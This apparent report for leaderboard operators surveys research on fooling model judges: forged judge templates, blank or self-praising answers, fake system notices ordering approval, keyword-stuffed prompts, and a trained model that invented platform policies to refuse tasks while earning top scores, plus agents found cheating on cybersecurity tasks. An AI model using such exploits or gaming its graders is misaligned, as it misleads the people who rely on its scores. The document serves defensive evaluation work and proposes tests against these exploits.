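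None of these defenses addresses the cause, which is that the judge cannot reliably tell the operator's text from the entrant's. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives benchmark designers a checklist that addresses this more directly. It recommends putting clear markers around the entrant's text, removing or neutralizing anything in it that looks like an instruction, making the judge reply in a fixed format, and checking the judge's scores against simple rules where possible.

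Markers alone are not enough, because all three leaderboards already had them and the null models copied them. The operator also has to neutralize any copy of a marker inside an answer, or generate new random markers for each comparison so that an entrant can't know them. Removing everything that looks like an instruction is riskier, because many honest answers are instructions, such as recipes or software installation guides. Better separation makes forgery harder, but the judge is a language model that also reads the marked text, so it may still follow a command there.

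### Judges that accept a blank space

Some judges can be fooled without a forged template. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied judges that are given a question and its correct answer, and decide whether a model's response is correct. The researchers noticed the problem when a model in training began to write little more than openers such as "Solution" and the judge kept rewarding it.

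They then gave the judges ten responses with no content to five sets of questions, mostly mathematics and general reasoning. The responses included a blank space, a colon, "Thought process:" and the word for "solution" in several languages, so every acceptance was an error. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of them and Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%. The leading commercial models accepted fewer, with 14.6% for GPT-4o, 12.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 6.0% for OpenAI's o1.

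The averages don't show that a judge can pass on one set of questions and fail badly on another. Claude Sonnet 4 never accepted a blank space as an answer on a set of mixed factual and commonsense questions, but it accepted one for 57.7% of the problems in MATH, a set of high school mathematics problems.

Ordinary validation against human raters would have missed this. On real responses, Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human graders almost as well as GPT-4o, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 against 0.90 (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance), but it accepted empty responses more than four times as often as GPT-4o. Human raters usually grade real attempts, so agreement with them doesn't measure how a judge treats an answer that no honest system would write.

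Zhao and colleagues also tried several remedies. Having the judge reason step by step and take a majority vote over five attempts lowered the average error of Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised that of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%. Removing the question from the judge's input helped a great deal on mathematics. On grade school problems, the larger model's error fell from 87.6% to zero. But this works only if the judge has a correct answer to compare with, and a judge of travel posts needs to see what the user asked for.

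Retraining worked best. Zhao and colleagues took 160,000 graded responses, added 20,000 opening sentences labeled as wrong, and trained Qwen2.5-7B on the combined set. Its average error fell to 0.1%, and its agreement with human graders rose from 0.80 to 0.90. Most of this improvement came from the ordinary examples, since a model trained on the original 160,000 alone had an average error of 1.1%. The extra examples mattered more for the worst-case error, which fell from 11.5% to 2.9%.

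These findings apply most directly to leaderboards where the judge grades one answer at a time against a rubric or a correct answer. In a pairwise comparison, a blank space would have to beat a full answer from the reference model, which is probably much harder.

### Evidence on newer judges

Most of this evidence comes from judges that were available in 2023 to 2025, and current models may not fall for the same text. Even recent papers can test old models. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (October 2026) reports that four kinds of attack succeeded between 25% and 46% of the time, but the judges were GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are both more than two years old. Its results do show that the setup matters as well as the judge, because direct commands, which had scored nothing on AlpacaEval, were among the attacks that succeeded.

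In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) tested somewhat newer judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They edited real responses, rather than submitting empty or constant answers, and checked whether the judges reacted correctly. No judge was reliable on all four benchmarks. In one test, they changed 16 records of an agent's work so that each violated the grading rules. Claude Opus 4.5 judged 11 of them correctly, and the older GPT-4o judged 14 correctly. On most of the benchmarks, changes that affected only the layout, such as extra blank lines, caused more judging errors than rewording did.

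Each test had only 10 to 16 items, too few to rank the judges, but the results suggest that newer models still react to features that should be irrelevant. Neither work covers the frontier models that judge leaderboards in late 2026, so an operator who uses one has to run the tests on it.

### Tests to run before opening a leaderboard

Wang and colleagues recommend running an agent that gives an empty response to every task and treating any score above zero as a flaw. A few more test entries are worth adding for a model-judged leaderboard.

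| Test entry | What a high score would reveal |
|---|---|
| Empty answers, a blank space, a single punctuation mark | The judge or the scoring software gives credit for missing work |
| One constant answer that praises itself | The judge believes what an answer claims about its own quality |
| One constant answer that imitates this leaderboard's own template | The judge mistakes the entrant's text for the operator's |
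| A good system's answers, shuffled so that each goes to the wrong prompt | The judge rewards style regardless of relevance |
| Good answers edited to be wrong, with the same length and layout | The judge does not check the content |

The first four entries should lose nearly every pairwise comparison, or score close to 1 on a scale from 1 to 10. On a list of 805 prompts, a win rate of 1% has a standard error of about 0.35 percentage points, so luck does not explain a constant answer that wins 5% of the time. If the judge can declare ties, the operator should count them separately, because a tie between an empty answer and a full one also reveals a fault in the judge.

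The fifth entry needs a comparison instead of a fixed target. The operator scores both the original answers and the edited ones, and the edited answers should score much lower. If the two scores are close, the judge is mainly rewarding presentation.

A low overall error rate can hide a failure on one type of prompt, so the operator should break the results down by type. For example, a judge that accepts blank answers to half the mathematics questions and to nothing else will have a low overall error rate if few of the prompts are mathematics. Comparing scores before and after length control, and verdicts with the answers in each order, also helps locate weaknesses. If a useless entry gains from the length correction, that suggests a flaw in the correction, and if it wins only when it comes first, that suggests the judge favors the first answer.

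### What passing these tests proves

Passing shows only that the exploits someone tried have failed. Before presenting their own cheat against AlpacaEval, the researchers adapted three earlier published attacks to the null model. The best had a length-controlled win rate of 0.6%, and the other two scored zero. An operator who had tested only those three would have declared the judge safe, and the template forgery would then have taken first place.

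Wang and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale. They built BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to search for exploits, and ran it on ten popular benchmarks for AI agents. On nine of them, it achieved nearly perfect scores without solving a single task. Most of these benchmarks use programs instead of model judges to score results, and the main flaws were in the surrounding software. In WebArena, which partly relies on a model judge, the agent could access the correct answers.

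A second agent then repaired the flaws. Almost all of the original exploits stopped working, so a retest with those exploits would have made the benchmarks look secure. But when BenchJack searched again, it found new exploits. The repairs had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half in only four benchmarks. Those four had sounder original designs, with features such as strict separation between the agent and the scoring software. Three rounds of attack and repair brought the share of exploitable tasks below 10% in all four, and to zero in two of them.

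An operator of a model-judged leaderboard can copy this procedure by running a new search for exploits after every change to the judge or template. Even if a search finds none, an attacker with a stronger model, a larger budget or a new idea could still find one.

### Would published answers expose the cheating?

One reply is that such cheating is easy to detect. The null model's file contains the same strange text 805 times, so a duplicate check would catch it in seconds. A company caught doing this would probably lose more than it gained from a high rank. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* describes its experiments as a proof of concept and does not report that any real entrant has used the method.

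This reply is right about the null model, and it is a good reason to publish answers. But a cheat can be less obvious. The researchers also appended their text to ordinary answers from GPT-3.5. With an open-source judge, the win rate of these combined answers started high and rose above 90% with optimization. Every answer in that file is different, so a duplicate check would find nothing. A search for copied template markers would still work, because an honest answer rarely contains them.

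*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* distinguishes attacks that give the judge a command, which a filter can recognize by their wording, from attacks that work through the content of the answer. Attacks through content are harder to find, and an operator has to check whether several judges reach consistent verdicts to detect them.

Publication also helps only if someone reads the files carefully. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) used a model judge, automatic checks and human review to examine 1,518 records of AI agents attempting cybersecurity tasks. They found cheating in 37.1% of successful attempts under normal conditions, and 21 of the 22 models cheated. Earlier audits of the same kind of task had found cheating in 0.3% to 3.4% of records. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of successful attempts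 and the second is a share of all records, but Kouremetis and colleagues conclude that cheating was far more common than those audits had suggested.

Some leaderboards can't publish all the answers because they would reveal prompts the operator wants to keep secret. They can still run the automatic searches on every entry and show a sample of answers to an outside reviewer. It is best to do this before posting a score, because a false first place attracts publicity as soon as it appears.

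## Testing for entrants trained or tuned towards the judge

A developer can overfit a judge without looking for its weaknesses, whereas forging the judge's template takes deliberate work. Four common ways to overfit are training a model with the judge's scores as the reward, rewriting a system's instructions until the judge prefers the results, training on answers from the judge or a related model, and training on data that resembles the test. These methods are ordinary and often do improve a language model, so knowing which one a developer used isn't enough to tell whether an entrant deserves its higher score.

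### Training with a judge as the reward

In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt, a judge scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Developers use it for requests such as medical advice, where no program can check the answer.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical prompts, with GPT-4o mini checking its answers against a rubric. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs 20 times as much, both graded the model on a separate medical benchmark. The scores from both judges rose for about 240 steps. GPT-4o mini's then climbed to 72%, while Sonnet's fell from its peak of 31.2% and was lower at step 600 than at step 240. In a similar experiment with science prompts, the score Sonnet gave dropped 22 points from its peak.

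Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall in 2022 with small reward models. Because of it, two developers can use the same method and the same judge, and one can end up with a better model and the other with a worse one, depending on when they stop, and the worse model would score higher with the training judge.

A trained model can also carry a judge's errors over to questions it has never seen. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026), one judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states. The model trained with that judge refused to name 98% of such capitals on new questions, and its overall accuracy and abstention rates did not reveal the loss. But when a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model memorized it for that question only.

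### Answers that fooled a second judge

Yang and colleagues needed only a stronger second judge to detect the decline. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found a case where second and even third judges approved of useless answers.

Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, as a "gold-standard" judge that stood in for true quality. They used about 164,000 examples that it had scored from 0 to 9 to train smaller judges, built from Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They trained the non-reasoning judges to output only a score. They trained the reasoning judges to reproduce the gold judge's written reasoning as well, and then used reinforcement learning to train them to predict its scores. Each small judge then supplied the reward for training three other models, the largest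 of which was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The gold judge scored the trained models' responses to 1,000 held-out prompts.

The non-reasoning judges led to ordinary reward hacking. Most models eventually received the top score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their scores from the gold judge collapsed. Larger judges allowed a higher peak in the gold judge's scores and delayed the collapse, but did not prevent it. A penalty for drifting from the original model did not prevent it either, nor did a rubric that the gold judge had written for each prompt.

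With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold judge's scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. Liu and colleagues read the answers and found that the higher scores were not the success they appeared to be.

One prompt asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The trained Llama model refused, citing a platform policy against writing text. It then added a line marking the end of its response, a comment that the response had correctly refused, and a made-up policy that banned 350-word essays and advice about habits. The gold judge treated the policy as real, wrote that it saw no adversarial content, and gave the answer a 9. Liu and colleagues checked over 100 of the model's answers by hand and found the same strategy throughout.

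Nobody had deliberately taught the model to do this. The judge's instructions even included a rule to treat adversarial text as very poor quality, because earlier trial runs had produced similar tricks. Liu and colleagues rewrote the gold judge's instructions several more times to target the fake policies, but the fake policies still worked on it.

The model also did well on Arena-Hard's second version, which has different prompts and a different judge. GPT-4.1 compares each answer with a reference answer, which comes from Gemini 2.0 Flash for the 250 creative writing prompts and from o3-mini for the 500 hard prompts. Liu and colleagues entered this Llama model, which was trained with a judge that scores single answers, and another Llama model trained with a judge that compares pairs. The table shows both models' win rates alongside those of well-known systems, with and without style control.

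| System | Creative writing, style control | Hard prompts, style control | Creative writing, raw | Hard prompts, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% | 89.3% | 80.8% |
| **Llama-3.1-8B, pairwise training judge** | 90.8% | 86.2% | 99.2% | 97.2% |
| **Llama-3.1-8B, single-answer training judge** | 89.6% | 39.1% | 85.6% | 34.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2% | 48.5% | 85.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% | 88.8% | 70.1% |
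| o4-mini (high) | 79.8% | 81.2% | 66.7% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 60.6% | 67.6% | 61.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 72.5% | 47.9% | 66.9% | 40.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.8% | 12.0% | 70.9% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.2% | 38.2% | 63.6% | 37.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47.2% | 27.4% | 22.8% | 16.2% |

On creative writing, both small models ranked above Gemini 2.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 was the judge, so it preferred their answers to the reference more often than it preferred its own. The pairwise version also nearly matched o3 on the hard prompts. It wrote extra requirements into its answers, as if the user had asked for them, and then met them. GPT-4.1 often treated these requirements as the user's and marked down the reference answer for ignoring them. Style control lowered the pairwise version's win rates by 8 to 11 points, but that version stayed in second place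 on both sets. The other version's scores rose under style control.

There are several reasons not to generalize too far. The two models trained from Qwen models did not do as well as the Llama models. Liu and colleagues collected no human ratings, although few people would probably prefer a fake refusal to the essay they asked for. And gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 both come from OpenAI, so the experiment doesn't show whether a judge from another company would have made the same mistake. But a full training run took about 120 hours on 64 GPUs, and that cost would not deter a company that wanted a high rank.

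The experiment also casts doubt on the common practice of choosing the judge that agrees best with a trusted assessor on a fixed set of answers. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the gold judge, the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge with rubrics scored 89.7 and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9. These figures did not indicate how training against either judge would turn out. Models trained against the first got low gold scores, while models trained against the second got high gold scores for worthless answers.

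In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used the same gpt-oss-120b to check answers against rubrics during training, and there it looked much safer as a judge. They compared its verdicts with those of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On medical prompts, all three rejected between 15% and 21% of the criteria that gpt-oss-120b had newly credited, and this share did not grow. When the weaker GPT-4o mini was the training judge, the share rose from 39% to 65%.

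One possible reason for the difference is that a rubric contains many narrow questions that a made-up policy doesn't answer. Another is that Mahmoud and colleagues stopped too early. Their medical results run to about step 450, but Liu and colleagues saw the jump only after step 700, though the steps in the two experiments are not the same size.

### Which exploit takes hold first

An operator who has tested a judge with empty answers, fake instructions and the like will have a list of exploits that it accepts. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which of these a model would learn first. Their idea is that training can reinforce an exploit only if the model happens to write it and the judge happens to reward it. They call the expected number of rewarded attempts the exposure:

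exposure = responses per training step × share of responses containing the exploit × share of those the judge accepts

In one run, the model wrote 256 responses per step. In 1.40% of its responses, it claimed that its answer was correct and that unspecified theorems would prove it, and the judge accepted this text 90% of the time. In 1.87% of responses, it wrote a fake system notice ordering the judge to approve, but the judge accepted that only 30% of the time.

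empty claim of proof: 256 × 0.0140 × 0.90 ≈ 3.2 rewarded responses per step

fake system notice: 256 × 0.0187 × 0.30 ≈ 1.4 rewarded responses per step

The prediction was that the claim of proof would win, and it took hold at step 60.

Lyu and colleagues ran 36 main experiments with seven judges, and an exploit took hold in 12 of them. In all 12, the first exploit to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. The exploit that the judge accepted most often came first in only 6, and the one that the model wrote most often came first in only 2.

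The model learned to exploit the vulnerable judges only when it trained on hard problems. The training method, GRPO, compares each response with others to the same prompt, here in groups of eight. On hard problems, these judges accepted only about a fifth of the responses early in training, so an exploit that passed stood out from its group and training reinforced it strongly. On easy problems, they accepted nearly two thirds, mostly because the answers were right, and training reinforced an accepted exploit less than half as strongly.

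These were small experiments under artificial conditions. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, the tasks were math problems with whole-number answers, and the judges had the correct answers. The model almost never wrote the 14 exploits on its own (19 of 174,760 responses), so Lyu and colleagues planted them in its earlier training data, in about a quarter of the examples in the main runs. The prediction also held in all six runs that planted just two exploits, in 3% to 3.8% of the examples. The work is good evidence about the order in which a model learns exploits, but it doesn't show how often they arise in normal training.

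If the same rule applies to open-ended answers, which is untested, a judge's mild preference for something models do constantly would matter sooner than a severe weakness they rarely trigger. Honest models constantly write long answers, headings and confident summaries, but hardly ever forge a template. Severe weaknesses could still become important later. In six of the runs, a second exploit took hold after the first, and the judge accepted the second more often in every case.

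### Tuning the instructions

A developer can overfit to a judge without training a model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes AI agents that reviewed contracts for clauses that broke company policy. A language model repeatedly rewrote an agent's instructions and kept the changes that raised the agent's scores. Part of each score came from a judge that compared the agent's explanations with those of human reviewers.

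The judge weighted certain keywords heavily. The optimizer found this by itself and instructed the agent to begin every explanation with a standard passage full of them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding bad clauses.

Wahi could see the difference because human reviewers had already marked the clauses, so the agent's findings had a score that didn't depend on how it phrased them. A leaderboard of travel posts has no such score. Wahi's case is from a field report with single runs, one family of models and mostly fewer than 20 cases per test, so it gives little reason to expect 80.0% elsewhere. But it does show that a developer can tune an entrant towards the judge just by editing instructions and querying the judge.

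### Learning from the judge's relatives

Many developers train small models on answers from larger ones, because paying people to write thousands of good answers is expensive. If the larger model also judges the leaderboard, the small model may have learned habits that this judge scores highly. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, call the resulting advantage preference leakage.

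They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. Then they trained separate copies of a small model, the "students", on each set of answers. The three large models judged the students against one another on the prompts from AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard. For each pair of students and their teachers, the leakage score is the average of two numbers, one per student:

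(win rate from its own teacher − mean win rate from both teachers) / mean win rate from both teachers

Suppose that GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 62% and Gemini gives the same student 38%. GPT-4o's figure is 12 points above the mean of 50%, so this student's number is 12/50, or 24%. Li, Sun and colleagues measured a value close to this for students built on Mistral-7B with these two teachers. They then varied how the judge was related to the source of the training answers, and how the students learned.

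| Source of the student's training | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| Answers from the judge itself | 23.6% |
| Answers from an earlier student of the judge | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Answers from a close relative of the judge, such as GPT-4o when GPT-4 Turbo judges | 8.9% |
| Answers from a more distant relative, such as GPT-4o when GPT-3.5 Turbo judges | 2.8% |
| The judge's choices between pairs of answers | 5.2% |
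| No training, only a few of the judge's answers as examples in the prompt | −2.7% |

A model that learned from the judge indirectly, through another model, gained almost as much as one trained directly on the judge's answers. Operators who ask developers where their data came from can miss this, because a developer may have trained on an open model's answers without knowing that this model had learned from the judge. Leakage also grew steadily with the share of the judge's answers in the training data, with no threshold below which it vanished.

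Not every pair showed the effect. Between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the score was −0.1% for the Mistral students and 1.7% for students built on a larger Qwen model. These judges could still have been biased, because the score measures how much two teachers disagree about their students, and it would also be near zero if both favored the same habits. An operator who used Llama 3.3 to check GPT-4o's verdicts might therefore miss a bias that the two models share.

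The advantage seems to come mostly from style. The judges could not reliably recognize their own students' answers, but a small classifier that Li, Sun and colleagues trained to tell the three students' answers apart was right 82.4% of the time. When another model rewrote the answers in a neutral style while keeping their content, the leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% for GPT and Gemini, but only from 18.8% to 14.6% for Llama and Gemini.

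There is little evidence from real leaderboards. Three Vicuna models, which Li, Sun and colleagues count as students of GPT-4, ranked on average 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0 than in human voting. With only three models, this difference could easily be chance.

### Training on data like the test

*The Leaderboard Illusion* includes an experiment on data from Chatbot Arena, whose users wrote the prompts that Arena-Hard draws on. The researchers fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model three times, changing only the share of training data from Arena conversations. GPT-4o compared each version's answers to Arena-Hard's 500 prompts with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

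| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, and the researchers had done nothing else to optimize it. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell slightly. *The Leaderboard Illusion* concludes that the gains are specific to Arena and raises the possibility of overfitting.

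But one judge and a multiple-choice test can't distinguish between several explanations for the gain. A model could become much better at conversation without scoring higher on MMLU, which doesn't involve writing for a user. Some of the gain may come from repeated questions, since 7.3% of Arena's prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. Some may come from a style that GPT-4o rates highly. And some is probably real improvement, because practicing on requests from actual users is a sensible way to get better at answering them.

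### Comparing the gain under different assessors

To separate real improvement from gains specific to the leaderboard's judge, the operator needs to compare the entrant with an earlier version, such as the open model it was built from. The leaderboard's judge, an unrelated judge, and people should each measure the gain between the two versions. Both versions answer the same new prompts, so overfitting to the old ones doesn't affect the result, and each assessor compares both sets of answers with the same reference.

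The operator should then look at how much each assessor's score changed between the two versions and ignore how high the scores are. As Yang and colleagues explain, a judge that is always 10 points too generous gives both versions 10 extra points, so the difference between them stays correct.

| Gain under the leaderboard's judge | Gain under the unrelated judge | Gain according to people | Likely explanation |
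|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | Large | The answers are better |
| Large | Small or none | Small or none | The entrant has overfitted to the leaderboard's judge |
| Large | Large | None, or a loss | Both judges reward the same exploit |
| Large | Small or none | Large | The unrelated judge misses the improvement, or people and the leaderboard's judge like the same surface features |

Suppose an entrant's win rate rose by 12 points with the leaderboard's judge, 5 with an unrelated judge and 4 with human raters. Roughly a third of the gain looks real, and most of the rest is overfitting to the leaderboard's judge.

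Gains are harder to compare when the scores start at different levels. If a judge already gave the old version a 90% win rate, the new version can gain at most 10 points. Converting win rates to log-odds, the scale on which a Bradley-Terry model measures strength, makes gains easier to compare. On that scale, a rise from 90% to 95% is a gain of 0.75, while a rise from 50% to 60% is only 0.41.

Small gaps can also be noise. If the errors were independent, the standard error on 805 prompts would be about 2.5 points for a gain and 3.5 for the gap between two judges' gains, so the 7-point gap in the example would be borderline. Using the same prompts throughout should reduce these standard errors, because a prompt that happens to suit the entrant affects several measurements alike. People usually rate fewer answers, and with 200 prompts the standard error of a human-rated gain is about 5 points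 under the same assumptions, too large to distinguish a 4-point gain from none.

#### When two judges agree and are both wrong

Operators should worry most about a gain that appears in two judges' scores but that people would reject. The clearest case is the fake refusals that Liu and colleagues found, which the training judge, the gold judge and GPT-4.1 all rewarded.

Sharing a rubric can have a similar effect even when the judges come from different companies. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with the stronger judge, other judges using the same rubrics agreed that it had improved. But judges without a rubric preferred the original model on 78.4% of prompts, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research. The trained model covered more of the points in the rubrics, but its answers became less accurate, less concise and less relevant. A useful second judge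 should therefore come from another developer, have its own instructions, and not be a likely source of the entrant's training data.

Reading some of the answers also helps. Anyone who opened a few of the Llama model's responses would have seen that it was refusing to write essays. Part of this reading can be automated. *Checking the Checkers* describes an auditing agent that examined training runs without access to the judge and flagged all six runs in which the model had learned to exploit the judge.

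#### When two judges disagree about a real gain

A gap between the judges doesn't prove overfitting either, because the second judge may be too weak to detect a real improvement. For instance, a model that has learned to write correct proofs may score no higher with a judge that can't check them.

The second judge may also have favored the old version. If that version had learned from Gemini's answers and the new one from GPT-4o's, Gemini as a judge would underrate the change, because its bias would differ between the versions and so wouldn't cancel out. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a judge's errors can change as a model trains, which is why they also examined the criteria on which the two judges disagreed. Another check is to have a third model rewrite both versions' answers in one neutral style and then judge them again. If the gain disappears, it probably came from style, although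 style is part of the quality of some answers, such as poems.

#### When training against a judge really helps

A developer should not lose credit just for training with a judge. *QUBRIC* (2026) reports on three models, each trained with a different judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated all three substantially better on Arena-Hard than the model they started from, including one trained with a Qwen judge. A gain that carries over to a judge from another company is moderately good evidence of better answers. Human ratings would strengthen that evidence, since both judges could favor longer answers.

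The experiments by Yang and colleagues suggest that much of the benefit comes early in training, before the model has learned the judge's errors. An operator who can get several saved versions from a developer can therefore compare the intermediate versions as well as the first and last. If the unrelated judge's score rises and then falls while the leaderboard judge's score keeps rising, the developer probably had a better model partway through training than the one on the leaderboard.

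## Holding back and replacing the test prompts

Comparing an entrant with its earlier version works only on prompts that the developer hasn't tuned for, so an operator has to hold some prompts back or keep writing new ones. The table lists the main options.

| Choice | How well it limits overfitting to the prompts | Can outsiders check the scores? | Can readers compare scores over time? |
|---|---|---|---|
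| Publish every prompt | Not at all | Yes | Yes, but later entrants may have trained on the prompts |
| Publish some prompts and hide the rest | Well on the hidden part, until it leaks | Partly, by rerunning the public part | Yes |
| Hide every prompt | Well, until the prompts leak | No | Yes |
| Replace the prompts on a schedule | Well just after each replacement | Yes, once the operator publishes the old prompts | Only if some entrants take both versions |
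| Hold one sealed examination | Best of all | Yes, after the event | Poorly |

All of these choices address overfitting to the prompts, and none of them addresses overfitting to the judge.

Publishing everything, as AlpacaEval does, lets anyone rerun the test, find faulty prompts and check the operator's arithmetic. It also lets developers train on the prompts, either deliberately or because a web crawl picked them up. The best-known evidence of this comes from GSM1k, a new set of grade-school math problems that researchers wrote in 2024 to match a popular public set called GSM8k. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) cites accuracy drops of up to 13% on the new problems for models in the Phi and Mistral families. Each problem has a single correct number as its answer, so a judge's taste can't explain the drop. These models are long out of date, but developers still train on text from the web.

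### A public part and a hidden part

*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) describes a current leaderboard that tests models on Thai law and publishes some of its prompts. Each model reads the facts of a real court case and gives a verdict, its reasoning and the statutes that apply. Three model judges grade the answer from 0 to 10 on the rubric that Thai bar examiners use, and the median grade is the final score.

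The benchmark has 1,670 cases in three parts. The operators published 498 of them, with the courts' answers and the judges' instructions. Another 500 stay hidden and determine the ranking. The remaining 672 are a reserve in case the hidden part leaks.

Developers can use the public part to test their systems, and outsiders can use it to see how the judges grade. The operators can also compare a model's scores on the public and hidden parts to check whether it has trained on the public cases. They drew both parts by the same recipe, balanced across 17 areas of law, and ran 13 open-weight models on them. The two scores differed by 0.05 points on average and by 0.16 at most, so a later model that scores, say, 0.6 points higher on the public part has probably trained on it. The operators also put a marker string in every published file so that developers who want to keep the files out of their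 training data can filter them.

A gap between public and private scores is a reliable warning of overfitting only if the two parts are equally hard, which an operator can't take for granted. ARC-AGI is a series of visual puzzle tests scored by exact answer, without a model judge. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on these tests, reports drops of 10% to 20% from public to private scores, though only 13 of the 66 papers it covers gave both. Overfitting could explain the drops, but ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* says that the public puzzles appear to be easier than the private ones, and that the organizers didn't know how much of this came from overfitting, contamination, small samples or uneven difficulty. A sensible precaution, taken for NitiBench+, is to measure the normal gap with models that can't have trained on the public part.

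A small gap isn't always a good sign either. ARC Prize, which runs ARC-AGI, also watches for a gap that narrows over time, because this can mean developers have started to overfit to the hidden puzzles as well. And operators can't use the gap to detect anything that raises both scores equally. The NitiBench+ cases, for example, come from real court decisions, which a model may have read in training whether or not the operators published the cases.

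### How a hidden set leaks through its scores

An operator who hides every prompt loses the alarm and needs more trust from users. Cioppa, Blua and colleagues (2026) describe how secrecy shifts confidence from the developer to the user in *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging*. When the developer holds all the test data, the developer is confident in the result but the user has little reason to be. If an independent party holds the data and shows it to nobody, the user can be confident that the developer didn't tune for it, but the developer can't tell what the system was tested on or whether faulty prompts caused a low score. On a public leaderboard, the user's confidence also depends on the operator being careful and honest, which outsiders can't check.

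Hidden prompts also become less useful over time, because every reported score reveals a little about them. A developer can change one feature of a system, resubmit it, and see whether the score moves. If the score rises when the system handles tables better, the hidden prompts probably include tables. The ARC-AGI organizers' paper, *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), acknowledges this problem. Four of their competitions between 2020 and 2024 used the same 100 private puzzles, and the paper estimates that participants received about 10,000 scores from them. ARC Prize's *3 month update* says the organizers lowered the daily submission limit to make such probing harder.

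The figure of 10,000 measures only exposure, and the organizers don't estimate how many points anyone gained. The scores were divided among many teams, so no single team could learn from all of them.

### Evidence from AssetOpsBench

A 2025 competition seems at first to show how badly scores can mislead once teams have tuned for them. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest between AI agents that answer questions about industrial equipment, such as which faults in a cooling unit its temperature sensors could detect. Teams improved how the agents plan their work in the planning track, and how they carry it out in the execution track.

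Teams never saw the questions, but after each submission they received a public score on 11 of them and a pass-or-fail mark for each. At the end, the organizers ran each team's best submission on 11 new questions. A language model graded the answers in both rounds.

| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 20 | 13 |
| Average public score | 54.0 | 54.6 |
| Average score on the new questions | 42.7 | 53.2 |
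| Rank correlation between the two scores | 0.69 (0.62 in an appendix) | −0.13 |

Patel and colleagues have too few data to establish their conclusion that public execution scores do not predict performance on hidden questions. With 13 teams, a measured correlation of −0.13 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. Each score is also based on 11 pass-or-fail results, so its standard error is about 15 percentage points, and two such scores would often disagree even without any tuning. The leader in the execution track fell from 8 correct answers to 5, which could easily be luck.

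The 11-point drop in the planning track looks more like overfitting, since some teams had made dozens of attempts and only the best one counted, but most of it could come from a single harder question. No agent passed the new question about which types of time series analysis the system supports, and missing it cost each team 9 points. Agents had passed the matching earlier question 79% of the time.

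Elsewhere, Patel and colleagues argue that the agents had not overfitted, because they completed 43% of the tasks in the first round and 47% in the second. This comparison isn't fair either, because the first figure covers about 244 runs per question, apparently including the teams' early failures, while the second covers 35 runs of the versions the organizers had selected.

The competition is better evidence about how large a hidden set should be than about whether hiding it helps, because eleven questions are too few to detect overfitting or rule it out. The scoring formula also gave the public score twice the weight of the score on new questions. An operator who holds questions back because the public score may be inflated should give the hidden questions more weight than the public score.

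### The Ladder

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how an attacker could exploit a test of yes-or-no questions using only total scores. The attacker submits many sets of random answers, keeps the sets that score above 50%, and then answers each question in the final entry by majority vote among them. Each of these sets matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these advantages.

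On an 805-question test, 100 random submissions would raise the attacker's expected score from 50% to about 58%, and 1,000 would raise it to about 74%. On new questions, the attacker's expected score would still be 50%.

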